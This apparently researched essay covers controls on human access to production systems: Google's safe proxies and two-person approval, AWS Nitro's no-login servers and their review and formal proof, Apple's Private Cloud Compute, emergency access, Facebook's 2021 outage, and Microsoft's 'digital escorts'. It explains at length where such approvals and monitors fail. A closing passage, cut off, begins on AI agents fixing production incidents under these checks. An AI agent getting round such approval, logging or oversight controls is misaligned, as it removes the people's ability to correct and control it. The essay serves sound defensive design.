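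Another weakness is that people can make mistakes when writing a proxy's policy. Google gives its teams templates, and sometimes generates the settings automatically, so that the default is safe. This should reduce careless errors, though a mistake in a widely used template would affect every team that relied on it.

A proxy is also an attractive target, because so many powerful commands pass through it. Google says the proxy has no great powers of its own, because it passes on the requester's identity and acts on that person's behalf, never under its own role. An attacker who controls the proxy gains little if the system receiving the request can verify for itself who made it, but can claim to be an administrator if that system relies on the proxy to identify the requester. Google's description doesn't make clear which applies. The people who operate the proxy present a similar risk, and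 Czapiński and Wolafka's design requires them to work through a proxy too.

Engineers may still not want to use the proxy. They lose the direct connection they are used to, and may worry about being shut out during an outage. Google's main response is to give them emergency access for such cases. It also keeps the proxy's interface as close as possible to that of the system behind it.

*Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, a chapter by Adkins, Valchev and colleagues in the same Google book, recommends introducing such controls gradually. A company might first make giving a reason for access optional, then show an error message when the reason is inadequate, and refuse access only once most people are giving adequate reasons. The chapter also suggests that the team behind a new restriction should work under it before imposing it on others. Senior staff and system owners should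 not be exempt from approval.

### What a second person's approval proves

An approval in the log proves that someone using another authorized account agreed to the request, but not that they read it. Even an unread approval has some value, because a malicious engineer has to involve a witness, and an attacker with one stolen account has to steal a second or persuade its owner to approve the request. But an approver who agrees to everything is easy to persuade and will let every honest mistake through.

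How much approval reduces the risk of an outage depends on how closely approvers check requests. Suppose every dangerous command needs approval and approvers catch a share c of the mistakes. Czapiński and Wolafka's 75% chance of a major outage among 1,400 engineers then becomes 1 − (1 − 0.001 × (1 − c))^1400. That is 13% if approvers catch nine mistakes in ten, 50% if they catch half, and still 75% if they never look. Google doesn't report how often its approvers refuse a request, so outsiders can't tell which case is closest to its own.

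Careful approvers can also check the wrong thing. In April 2022, the software company Atlassian ran a script to remove an outdated app from its customers' sites. According to Atlassian (2022), the team that requested the deletion had supplied the IDs of whole sites instead of the app's IDs. Colleagues who reviewed the script focused on which API it called and how, and did not check the IDs. The API accepted both kinds of ID, and in 23 minutes the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

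A reviewer who reads `borg kill` but skips the cluster's name would be making a mistake similar to that of Atlassian's reviewers, who didn't notice that the script had been given site numbers instead of app numbers. Atlassian's trial run on 30 sites didn't catch the error either, because the team had the right numbers for that batch. An API that could delete only apps would have rejected the site numbers even if the reviewers missed them, which is a strong argument for narrow APIs.

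Even obvious errors sometimes get through. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) describes how the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the error, and a third caught it 90 minutes after the entry posted. Citigroup reversed the entry and lost no money, and said other controls would have stopped any payment. Production engineers can't always undo a mistake before it does harm. If someone stops a live service, the outage begins immediately, and a later reviewer can only shorten it.

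Hospitals have studied second checks more closely, because many require two nurses to verify certain drugs before giving them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses did the required check for between about half and nearly all doses, depending on the study. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague made them less likely to do it. The research it reviewed doesn't establish that double-checking reduces errors. An earlier review had found only three good studies, of which one showed a significant benefit, one showed none and one measured only whether nurses did the check.

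A recorded check may not have been an independent one. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's units, describes "primed" checks, in which the second nurse mainly confirms what the first has already done. The researchers considered these "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in rechecking an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Giving medicine is very different from running servers, but an engineer who approves the same routine command every day has the same reason to stop reading it.

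This is another argument for letting harmless commands through without approval, since people are more likely to read requests that are rare. Approvers also need to be able to refuse, and Barrett and colleagues conclude that the system has little value if they can't. They note that an engineer may be reluctant to reject a request from a manager, or from somebody standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers report a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit all or some of the approvals. Adkins and colleagues recommend writing down the grounds for refusal in advance, and letting reviewers decline or pass on a request they don't understand.

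Even careful approvers can't help if an attacker controls their computers. In a large company, the requester and approver typically use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over both and approve their own request. For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues propose three-factor authorization, in which the requester also confirms the action on a specially secured phone. This doesn't stop a malicious insider, who would confirm the request, so they recommend combining it with a second person's approval.

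## Systems built so that operators cannot log in

Google's controls make logins to production rare but keep them available for emergencies. The Nitro servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, give operators no way to log in, so an attacker who steals an operator's credentials can't log in either.

### What Nitro lets operators do

A hypervisor is the software that divides a server into virtual machines for different customers. Typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. Nitro, which AWS launched in 2017, moves storage and networking onto separate cards and leaves only a small hypervisor, which has no shell or SSH, on the main processor. A security chip protects the firmware, the low-level software that starts the server, from unauthorized changes.

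Operators maintain the servers through a limited set of administrative APIs. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), a review by the security firm NCC Group, describes the controls on these APIs. An operator first obtains a digital token that is valid only for particular resources and soon expires. Each server independently checks that the operator has permission before acting on a request. Quotas limit how many resources an operator can affect in a given period. A log records every request, including refused ones, and monitoring software alerts people to suspicious patterns. AWS tests the response to these alerts with a "red team" of employees who play the part of attackers.

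Google's general-purpose proxy can run almost any command if a colleague approves it, whereas Nitro's APIs can't run arbitrary commands. They also can't return a customer's data, move it to another machine or install a one-off patch on a single server, and no emergency procedure lifts these limits. No approval can turn a maintenance request into general access, so a careless approver is much less dangerous.

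Operators could still disrupt service. Redford and Kuan compare the damage from a malicious operator to a small hardware failure, which a cloud provider must handle anyway. That comparison holds only if the quotas keep the loss to a few servers rather than thousands, and they don't publish the numbers.

New software reaches the servers only through a deployment service that accepts tested and signed programs. This makes the development process a more important target. Nitro has no API that copies customers' memory, but a developer could try to add one. Redford and Kuan concluded that AWS's procedures would stop a malicious operator or developer from doing so. They gave no assurance about design changes that AWS might later choose, or be forced, to make.

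### What NCC Group reviewed

AWS commissioned the review in late 2022 and asked NCC Group to examine seven claims about Nitro servers in production:

- No AWS employee can log in to the server beneath a customer's virtual machine.
- No administrative API can reach customers' content on the server.
- No employee can access customers' content on the server's own storage or on encrypted network volumes.
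- No employee can access encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- The administrative APIs always require authentication and authorization.
- A log always records access to those APIs.
- The servers run only tested, signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can install code on them directly.

In AWS's announcement of the result, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Anthony Liguori quotes the main finding that, "as a matter of design", NCC Group found no gaps that would compromise the claims.

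The reviewers interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read internal design documents, one of them partly redacted. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine the code of individual components in depth. The review also excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro cards with their firmware and software, and the physical security of the data centers.

This method is well suited to finding a login route that the designers included on purpose, such as an emergency account, but it would not find one left in by mistake, such as a forgotten debugging feature in a card's firmware. Redford and Kuan acknowledge that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the machines match the design. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of AWS conference slides, lists the review as independent validation that affirmed all of Nitro's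 security claims, but the review affirmed them only as claims about the design.

### What the Isolation Engine proof covers

In 2026 AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that keeps virtual machines separate from one another. It is a mathematically verified version of part of what NCC Group had left out, and it runs on all EC2 virtual machines that use Graviton5, AWS's latest general-purpose processor.

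Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains why AWS split the engine off from the hypervisor. The hypervisor also contains device drivers and business logic, and it was not designed to be formally verified. It still controls which virtual machines to create and when they run, but it must now send any operation that touches a customer's data to the engine, which checks each request before performing it.

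The engineers began with a specification that states, for each operation, what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. For example, if the engine receives a request to switch on a virtual processor that is already running, it must return a particular error code and change nothing else. The engineers then proved that the code always finishes and does what the specification requires, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, to verify every step. The proof also rules out memory errors, such as reading past the end of a block of data, and errors that would crash the engine.

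A program can follow its specification exactly and still leak information, so confidentiality needed a separate proof. It uses a property called noninterference. Let s and t be two states of the machine that look identical to an observer, written s ~ t, although the private data in them differs. The property requires that

s ~ t implies step(s) ~ step(t)

for every step the system can take. As an illustration, imagine that the observer can see a public value but not a private one, and that an operation sets the public value to 1 only when the private value is 1. Two machines that looked the same before the operation may look different after it, which reveals the private value, so the operation violates the property. The theorem makes exceptions for information that a virtual machine is permitted to release. A companion result shows that operations on one virtual machine leave the private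 state of the others unchanged.

The model and proofs run to about 330,000 lines but don't yet cover everything the engine does. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement to other researchers, Mulligan (2025) said the engine behaved as specified "for all operations". A later conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues gives a narrower list, including the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management and some handling of memory faults. The engineers had yet to verify the management of attached devices and the virtual interrupt controller, which passes devices' signals to a virtual machine. A mistake in those parts could weaken isolation without contradicting anything the team has proved.

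The proof also assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the engine's source code into a runnable program, work correctly. In the launch announcement, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi said AWS planned to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Those reviewers could then judge whether the specification captures what customers mean by isolation, which a proof checker can't decide.

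The review and the proof thus support different parts of AWS's claim:

| Part of the system | NCC Group's review, 2023 | Isolation Engine proof, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative APIs and their permissions | Examined the design | Outside the proof |
| Release process for new software | Examined the design | Outside the proof |
| Hypervisor | Excluded | Covers the engine's core operations, on Graviton5 only |
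| Nitro cards and their firmware | Excluded | Outside the proof |
| Physical security | Excluded | Outside the proof |
| Whether machines in use match the design | No testing | Covers the engine's source code, if the compiler and hardware are correct |

Neither the review nor the proof rules out an outage caused by operators. The hypervisor still schedules virtual machines, so bad scheduling could stop a customer's work even while the engine kept the data private.

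### Debugging without access

AWS acknowledges that because its engineers have no general access to production hardware, they occasionally encounter a subtle fault that they can't debug on the server where it happened. If the customer asks, AWS works with them to reproduce the fault on Nitro hardware reserved for debugging. AWS calls this "less convenient" and says it has to test new versions to a higher standard as a result.

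The inconvenience depends on the fault. If the same series of requests crashes a virtual machine every time, the customer can repeat them on the debugging hardware. A race condition like the one behind the October 2025 outage might never recur there. A fault in one defective part may not exist on the debugging hardware, and Redford and Kuan report that Nitro's controls prevent anyone from moving a component in use from production to another environment. The design lets a component return to its initial secure state, but that could erase evidence of the fault.

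AWS also needs help from the customer, who may be busy or unwilling to share the program that triggers the fault. AWS doesn't say how often this happens or how long such cases take to resolve. It has many similar servers, so it can probably often retire a suspect one without finding out what went wrong. Retiring a server deals with a broken part, but doesn't fix a bug in software that every server runs.

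### Where the claim stops

Nitro's restrictions apply to AWS's staff and systems. Customers can still log in to their own virtual machines and run any command. Nitro therefore doesn't protect a company that trains an AI model on rented EC2 machines from its own engineers' typing errors. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers with very sensitive data to build virtual machines without interactive access, make their storage read-only and accept only authenticated, logged API calls. Customers can also choose unencrypted network volumes, which AWS's claim about stored data doesn't cover.

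AWS names five services that give its operators no technical means of reaching customer data:

- EC2, through Nitro
- Key Management Service, which manages encryption keys
- Lambda, which runs short programs on demand
- Elastic Kubernetes Service, which runs containers
- Wickr, a messaging service

AWS presents these as examples, so there may be others. It does not name DynamoDB or S3, its file storage service. For S3, it says customers can encrypt their data so that AWS can't use the keys without their authorization.

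Elsewhere, AWS relies on controls that restrict staff access. Staff work through secure interfaces that require an up-to-date workstation and a hardware security token, and that issue short-lived credentials. Sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. Staff have no shared accounts, so AWS can trace each action to an individual. AWS automatically updates employees' permissions when they change roles or leave. It adds restrictions and monitoring when someone needs to troubleshoot a system that may hold customer data.

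An administrator who controls a machine may also be able to alter its logs. To make this harder, AWS's logging software quickly copies each record to a central system run by the security team, and an alarm goes off if the software stops working. Separate teams operate the systems that grant access and the systems that monitor it. The security organization and the operators' managers also receive regular summaries of the operators' activity.

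These measures resemble Google's temporary grants and multi-party authorization, and share some of their weaknesses. AWS lists "bastion" services among the things it monitors. These are normally gateways that staff use to log in to other machines, so some AWS systems probably still accept logins. AWS doesn't report how many employees can get access to customer data or how often colleagues refuse their requests. Nitro's promise is easier to assess because an outsider can ask whether a login route exists at all. With the other services, much depends on how carefully people grant and review access.

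### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple applies a similar rule to AI inference, or running a trained model to answer a request. Its Private Cloud Compute handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. The server has to read the request to answer it, so Apple can't keep the data encrypted throughout.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) argues that emergency access is especially dangerous in an ordinary cloud service. An administrator backing up a server in a hurry during an outage might accidentally copy users' private data, and criminals seek administrators' credentials to get the same access. Apple therefore left out remote shells and interactive debugging tools, and gave its staff no way to bypass the privacy protections, even in a severe incident. The servers can't load extra software while running, so nobody can add a shell later.

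The servers also have no general-purpose logging. Operators receive only measurements and log entries that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance, because a detailed error log could expose a user's request even with the shell removed. Each server deletes the request after replying, and changes its storage encryption keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

NCC Group could not confirm that AWS's machines matched their design. Apple tries to let each user's device check this for Apple's servers. Before sending a request, the device fetches a signed statement that identifies the server's software by its cryptographic fingerprint. It encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple cannot remove an entry from this log unnoticed. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it.

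The check has limits. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a software version after it enters the log, so devices may trust a version that outsiders cannot yet examine. The signed statement is also only as reliable as the hardware that produces it. To address this risk, Apple takes high-resolution images of components during manufacture and inspects the servers again on arrival, with an outside observer monitoring the process.

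In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, where it uses NVIDIA's AI processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the ban on privileged access and applies it to the firmware and operating systems beneath Apple's own software. Apple decides which software its devices will trust, even though Google hosts the machines. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview that summer, so the service began in Google's data centers without all of them.

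A service is much easier to run without operator logins if its requests are short and can be repeated. A server keeps nothing from one request to the next, so operators can restart a faulty one and lose only the requests in progress, which users can retry on another server. Engineers can also investigate many faults by sending made-up requests to a test machine running the same software.

A high volume of requests also helps engineers find rare bugs. A service that answers 50 million requests a day will encounter a one-in-a-million bug about 50 times. Simple error counts could link the bug to a particular software version without anyone reading a user's request. A job that runs for weeks, such as training a model, gives engineers fewer chances to see a rare fault, and restarting it may discard hours of work.

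Even for short requests, some faults remain hard to diagnose. If a bug appears only with one person's unusual document, Apple's engineers may see that a request failed but can't retrieve the document to find out why. They would need the user to send it, much as AWS needs customers' help to reproduce a fault on separate hardware.

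## The human access that remained

Google has not removed all human access to production, because some faults are too complex to debug through a safe proxy, some machines serve no users, and some services are not ready for the strictest controls. Google also needs a way back in if it locks itself out. Microsoft keeps another kind of access, in which one person works on a customer's system while another supervises. For almost a decade, the supervisors on some US defense systems often lacked the skills to judge the work.

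### Google's exceptions

A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure, the software closest to the hardware, still use shells on production machines. Google allows this because proxies are impractical for the most complex problems these teams debug, probably partly because they would slow the work down. An engineer tracing a fault in an operating system may run dozens of commands, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. A colleague might have to approve each command if it went through a proxy.

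When an SRE needs a shell in an emergency, Google requires a business reason and a colleague's approval for each session. The colleague approves the session before anyone knows what the engineer will type, but Google logs a complete transcript, so reviewers can find out afterwards what happened.

Development teams can use shells on the test machines where they try out new hardware and low-level software. These machines run no production services, so a mistyped command can't cause an outage for users. Engineers can also debug a faulty driver there before it reaches production, which reduces the need for shells elsewhere. AWS's separate debugging hardware serves a similar purpose. This access is safe only if test machines hold no credentials that work in production, because an attacker who broke into one could use those credentials to reach production systems.

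The third exception covers services that haven't yet adopted the strongest controls. Google's most sensitive services already have these controls, and so do Borg, the internal database Spanner, and customer products such as Cloud SQL. Other services have unusual requirements and need more time to adopt them. Google accepts that some early-stage and experimental programs will always run without Binary Authorization for Borg.

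Google limits the danger that such programs pose to others. Programs on the same machine share an operating system, so an attacker who takes over a poorly protected program might exploit a flaw in the operating system to reach the others. Google therefore sorts programs into four classes by sensitivity and tries to run each class on separate machines. Foundational services, such as those that manage identities, always have dedicated machines. This separation makes a loosely controlled experiment much less likely to endanger the identity system, but it does not protect the experiment itself.

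### Getting back in after a lockout

In a lockout, the systems that control access shut out the people who could repair them. For example, a faulty update to a permission system could remove every engineer's permissions, including those of the engineers who could reverse the update and the colleagues who would normally approve an emergency request. If emergency access strictly required a second person's approval, everyone would remain locked out.

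For this case alone, Google lets one person open a shell without approval. The engineer uses SSH keys that Google generates through a separate, auditable process and stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware. An SSH key is a secret that proves its holder's identity. A machine can normally check it against a matching public key it already has, without contacting another service, so the key can still work when the usual permission systems fail.

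Because the keys are stored offline, an attacker who has broken into Google's network can't copy them, and a network failure can't make a key unavailable to someone who has the device. The tamper-resistant hardware makes it difficult for a thief to extract the key. An attacker who steals an engineer's password still needs the device. These measures partly make up for dropping the approval requirement.

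Google logs a complete transcript of every session that uses these keys. Barrett and colleagues warned that transcripts can be hard to audit, but lockouts should be rare enough for someone to review each transcript carefully. Keeping the transcript trustworthy is harder. An engineer with full control of a machine may be able to alter a log stored on it, and a severe outage could prevent the machine from sending the log elsewhere. Even an accurate transcript only helps people understand damage after it has happened.

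### What an emergency route can depend on

Most failures are less severe than a lockout, and Czapiński and Wolafka's emergency plan for safe proxies covers several of them. The table adds Google's offline keys to that plan. The right-hand column lists what each route probably still needs, judging from the design.

| What has failed | Emergency route | What the route still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval service | Its SREs help, or the engineer acts alone and gives a reason | The proxy, and a way to submit the reason |
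| Another service the proxy depends on | That service's own emergency route, or the proxy's emergency mode | The proxy's own program, and SREs who can change its settings |
| The proxy | Temporary membership of the production groups that once had direct access | The system that grants membership, and a direct connection to the service |
| The systems that control access | Offline SSH keys | Someone with a key, and a network connection to the machine |

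The plan is based on the rule that an emergency route must not depend on whatever has failed. This rule is hard to follow because many dependencies are indirect. Suppose the approval service fails because its database is down. An engineer asks to act alone, but the form for recording the reason uses the same database, so neither route works. AWS's engineers had a similar problem during the DynamoDB outage, when many of their repair tools relied on the component that had failed.

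In Czapiński and Wolafka's design, the SREs who operate the proxy also work through a proxy and need approval. If both proxies use the same approval service, its failure could stop these SREs from switching on the emergency mode meant for such failures. They need a way to switch it on without the approval service.

Each step down the table also removes some protection. An engineer who acts without approval is still limited to the commands the proxy permits, and the proxy still logs them. In the proxy's emergency mode, the logs may exist only on the proxy's machine. An engineer who belongs directly to a production group is free of the proxy's restrictions and again has the powers Google had set out to take away.

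Engineers should therefore use the most limited route that avoids the fault, but to choose it they need to know what has failed. That can be difficult early in an outage, when an engineer waiting for a command to run may not be able to tell whether the approval service is broken or a colleague is slow to respond.

### Facebook's outage in October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, the company now called Meta, lost both its normal and its emergency access to its data centers. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, puts the length of the outage at about six hours. The company's engineering blog, Facebook (2021), described the sequence the next day:

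1. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure spare capacity on Facebook's backbone, the fiber-optic network that links its data centers, shut down every connection in the network.
2. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.
3. Facebook's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centers. Their design treated this as a sign that their own connection was unhealthy, so they stopped announcing their location to the rest of the internet.
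4. The DNS servers still worked, but nobody could reach them. Users couldn't find Facebook, and many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate stopped working.

The command would have satisfied the wording of the Zero Touch Prod rule, which allows people to start a change if software checks it first, but the check wrongly let it through. The protective feature in the DNS servers then made matters worse. Withdrawing one faulty site makes sense when others can take over, but all the sites lost contact at once and withdrew.

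Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centers over the normal network. Their out-of-band access, a separate means of managing equipment when the main network fails, was also down, and Facebook did not explain why. The company had to send engineers to the data centers to debug and restart the systems in person.

Out-of-band access should follow the design rule, but it evidently didn't in this outage. On-site access met the rule because a person standing next to a router needs neither the backbone nor DNS to work on it, but it was slow. Facebook had designed its data centers to be hard to enter, and its servers and routers to be hard to modify even from inside, so engineers lost more time activating the secure procedures needed to get in.

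Facebook concluded that much better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That is plausible, but the company published no figures for the delay or for the attacks its precautions had prevented. If the precautions added two hours to an outage that happens once in ten years, they would add an average of 12 minutes of downtime a year. Many companies would accept that to keep intruders away from routers that can disconnect all their data centers. The added downtime would be greater if the precautions also slowed recovery from smaller and more frequent failures.

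Google could face a similar delay. Its offline keys let an engineer bypass a broken permission system, but they don't restore access when the network is down. If the network failed completely, somebody would have to go to the machines, which Google protects with six layers of physical controls. Google also hardens the machines against people with physical access and restricts technicians to tasks with a valid business reason. These protections could also delay an engineer who arrives to fix an outage without the usual paperwork.

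Facebook had at least practiced another part of the recovery, restoring the load. In regular "storm" drills, it takes a service, a data center or an entire region offline to test the rest of its systems. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts during the outage, so turning everything on at once could have damaged electrical systems, and a surge of traffic could have caused new crashes. Engineers restored the load gradually, which Facebook said the drills had prepared them to do. It had never simulated losing the whole backbone, the failure that made it so hard for engineers to get in.

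### Keeping emergency use rare

Emergency access can be the quickest way to finish a job, so engineers may be tempted to use it when there is no emergency. Alerts discourage this, because an engineer who acts without approval can expect questions from security staff. An alert can also help stop an attack in progress. Google monitors temporary access grants and their use in real time, partly to detect attackers who have taken over an engineer's account.

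Google reviews each emergency access request afterward to find the missing tool behind it. Alerts don't address that cause, and a reprimand would leave the next engineer with the same problem.

Czapiński and Wolafka also suggest counting how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. The total number of uses can be misleading because it also depends on how many outages there were. Suppose a team uses emergency access 12 times in one month, ten of them during outages, and four times in the next, none during outages. Its total has fallen, but its non-emergency use has doubled from two to four.

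Counting only non-emergency use also avoids penalizing engineers who respond to a real outage. If managers tried to reduce the total, an engineer might hesitate to use emergency access during one. People can still get around the narrower count by describing ordinary work as urgent. Google makes this harder by requiring some requests to refer to an ongoing emergency, although software can't easily check that the access was related to it.

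The more successful these measures are, the less practice engineers get with the emergency route. They may forget how it works, and a change elsewhere may break it without anyone noticing. A count of zero emergency uses could therefore mean either that the normal tools are excellent or that the emergency route no longer works. Regular drills can show which, provided they shut off the normal route and make engineers rely on the emergency one.

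### Temporary access at Microsoft

Microsoft calls its version of temporary permission just-in-time access. In its Azure cloud, an employee who needs to see a customer's data to solve a problem must first ask the customer. If the customer agrees, the employee gets access that expires after a short period, and Microsoft logs everything they do with it. Microsoft names Customer Lockbox as one of the tools that give customers control over this access.

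Google's temporary grants work in much the same way, but a colleague approves them. A customer is more independent, but one whose service is broken has a strong incentive to agree to whatever might fix it. Customers know whether they asked for help, but they are less likely to know what the Microsoft engineer's commands will do, so their approval is a better check on the purpose of the access than on the work.

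Microsoft requires the people who operate Azure's infrastructure to use Secure Access Workstations, computers it has hardened against phishing and other attacks. Microsoft says that by November 2025, all production access across its tenants (its separate cloud environments) required a locked-down device. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) adds that the company had moved higher-risk users to locked-down virtual desktops.

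The same report said that 99.6% of employees and devices had phishing-resistant sign-in, which a fake login page can't easily defeat. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) put the figure at 99.97% of user-device pairs. These percentages are evidence that attackers will find it harder to impersonate Microsoft's staff, but they don't measure how many staff can reach production or how often they do. A program to reduce high privileges, which was 78% complete in November 2025, covers applications, not people.

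### Digital escorts

Microsoft used a different form of supervision for some of the US government's cloud systems. The Defense Department required anyone who handled its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, but many of Microsoft's engineers worked in other countries, including China and India. So "digital escorts", US personnel with security clearances, entered commands for engineers who weren't allowed to do so themselves.

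ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, revealed the practice in July 2025. It had been used for nearly a decade on systems that held the government's most sensitive unclassified data. In a typical session, an engineer in China filed a work ticket, and an escort in the United States accepted it and met the engineer in a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or installing a bug fix, and sent the commands. The escort then pasted them into the government's system, often with little inspection.

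Many escorts lacked the skills to inspect the commands properly. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised for an escort in January 2025 with pay starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and specific technical skills were "highly preferred" or "nice to have". The company's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

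Cost was an important reason for the arrangement. Indy Crowley, who presented Microsoft's plans to federal officials, recalled that the Defense Department had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain its cloud directly. He considered this too expensive and described escorts as "the path of least resistance". A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy told ProPublica they had opposed using escorts as too risky, but that Crowley and another manager dismissed the objection. Crowley said he didn't recall the discussion.

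Microsoft defended the system by saying that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' systems or data, and that it trained escorts to protect sensitive data and use the relevant commands. It also cited automated code reviews and an internal process called Lockbox, in which a Microsoft employee in the United States reviews a request for signs of danger. Under this process, unlike Customer Lockbox, the customer does not review the request. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the escort system, said that audit logs and other controls left minimal risk.

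ProPublica identified no attack by an engineer working under escort, and noted how hard it would be to know whether one had taken place. Its reporting is still fairly strong evidence that escorting was a weak check, because it includes statements from Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who helped build the system. He acknowledged that escorts "would have no idea" if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, but argued that the range of systems an engineer could disrupt was limited.

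Microsoft also said it had told the government about the practice. ProPublica later obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, the plan said that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel". It did not mention that those personnel could be foreign engineers in China, or that the escorts could work for a staffing company.

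The department's technology agency accepted the plan. Kratos, an outside firm, assessed Microsoft's compliance each year and had seen demonstrations of the escort process. Microsoft paid for the assessments, as the government's rules allow, but Kratos denied that payment influenced its findings.

### Approval by someone who can't judge the command

An escort could end a session and file a report if something looked wrong, but one who couldn't read a script had few ways to notice. Unlike an approver who has stopped paying attention, such an escort would not have caught much more by watching closely, because harmful and harmless commands could look equally unfamiliar. An approver who can't read the commands may catch almost none of the dangerous ones in a well-disguised attack.

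Escorts were better suited to stopping engineers from seeing passwords, customer data or personal information, which Erickson said was their main purpose. A person can often recognize a password or a list of names on a screen without understanding the software that displayed it. But engineers in normal sessions could still learn details of how the government's cloud worked, and a hacker could use those details later.

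Erickson also pointed out that the system provided "a recording and a witness". Both can deter someone who fears being caught, and help investigators afterwards. They are less likely to deter an engineer who is beyond the reach of US law or under pressure from another government. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that Chinese citizens and companies would find it difficult to resist a direct request from security forces. The Insight Global escort was confident that someone would eventually detect a malicious update, but had "no idea" whether they would detect it before it did damage.

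Microsoft could have made less-skilled escorts more useful by restricting them to narrow APIs. An escort who can't read code can still check a request to restart one named server against the ticket. This would work for routine repairs, but less well for the unfamiliar faults that most need a specialist.

Normal approval records would not reveal the weakness. Microsoft could have passed an audit that checked only whether a cleared person was present at every session and entered every command. A better test would be to insert harmless but suspicious commands into some sessions and count how many the escorts stopped. Neither Microsoft nor the Pentagon has published results from such a test.

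### Changes after the investigation

Within days of the first article, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had stopped using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud. ProPublica also found that Microsoft had used them on systems belonging to parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the company suggested it would stop doing so there too. In August 2025, according to ProPublica, the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", ordered an outside audit, and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security.

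The Pentagon issued new rules for cloud providers in September. They restrict work on its cloud systems to people from "non-adversarial countries", so engineers in India or Europe may still take part. Escorts must also be "technically qualified" in the system or technology they provide access to, according to ProPublica. Providers must keep detailed logs that record the identities of the escort and the engineer, their countries of origin, the commands they ran, and the settings they changed.

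A defense act signed in December 2025 wrote the ban into law. It directed the defense secretary to keep people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from gaining direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud systems, as ProPublica reported. The word "indirect" matters because Microsoft had always said that its engineers in China had no direct access. The act also required the secretary to brief Congress by June 1, 2026, and annually for the next three years, on subjects including security incidents and how well the controls work.

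Requiring qualified escorts deals with the main weakness. US government guidelines for maintenance inside restricted buildings already called for escorts who were "technically qualified" as well as cleared. Microsoft adopted escorting for the cloud, but its escorts often lacked the technical qualifications. Following the rule may be expensive, because an escort who understands a system well enough to judge a specialist's commands could often do the work alone. That would bring back much of the cost that Microsoft had used escorts to avoid.

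Much also depends on how strictly the Pentagon interprets "qualified". In August it had left open the possibility that foreign engineers from some countries could continue to help under escort, with "view-only" access. This is very close to the old arrangement, in which engineers in China told someone else what to type into the government's systems. An engineer with view-only access can still cause the same harm unless the escort understands the instructions.

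## AI agents as operators of production

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. Google now lets one agent fix minor incidents in production without a person's approval. Under Hettich's wording of Zero Touch Prod, the agent counts as automation because no person takes part when the change happens. But it decides what to do case by case, as an engineer does, so some of the usual reasons for trusting automation don't apply.

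In the Google podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, Haria, a software engineer at the company, says that a person can work through an ordinary program's steps with pen and paper, whereas with an agent "there is no script anymore". Reviewers can approve an agent's code without knowing which commands it will run. Binary Authorization for Borg could confirm that the agent's program came from reviewed source code, but not that draining a given cluster at a given time is a good idea. Correcting an agent is also harder because it may respond differently to the same alert on different days, so one successful test doesn't prove that a correction worked.

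Agents therefore fit better under the part of the rule for people, which allows a change if software checks it first. Google has built its controls for agents on this principle.

Google's main reason for using agents is the volume of code changes. In *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues expect AI coding tools to increase the number of changes up to fourfold, which would be too many for engineers to supervise in the old way. In a shorter article also titled *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser say that Google doesn't need to replace conventional automation that already works and meets the company's needs.

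In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) compares putting an agent on call to building an automatic control system out of the most complex software people have ever made. This is worrying because much simpler programs caused AWS's DynamoDB outage by interacting in a way no one had foreseen.

### From an alert to a repair

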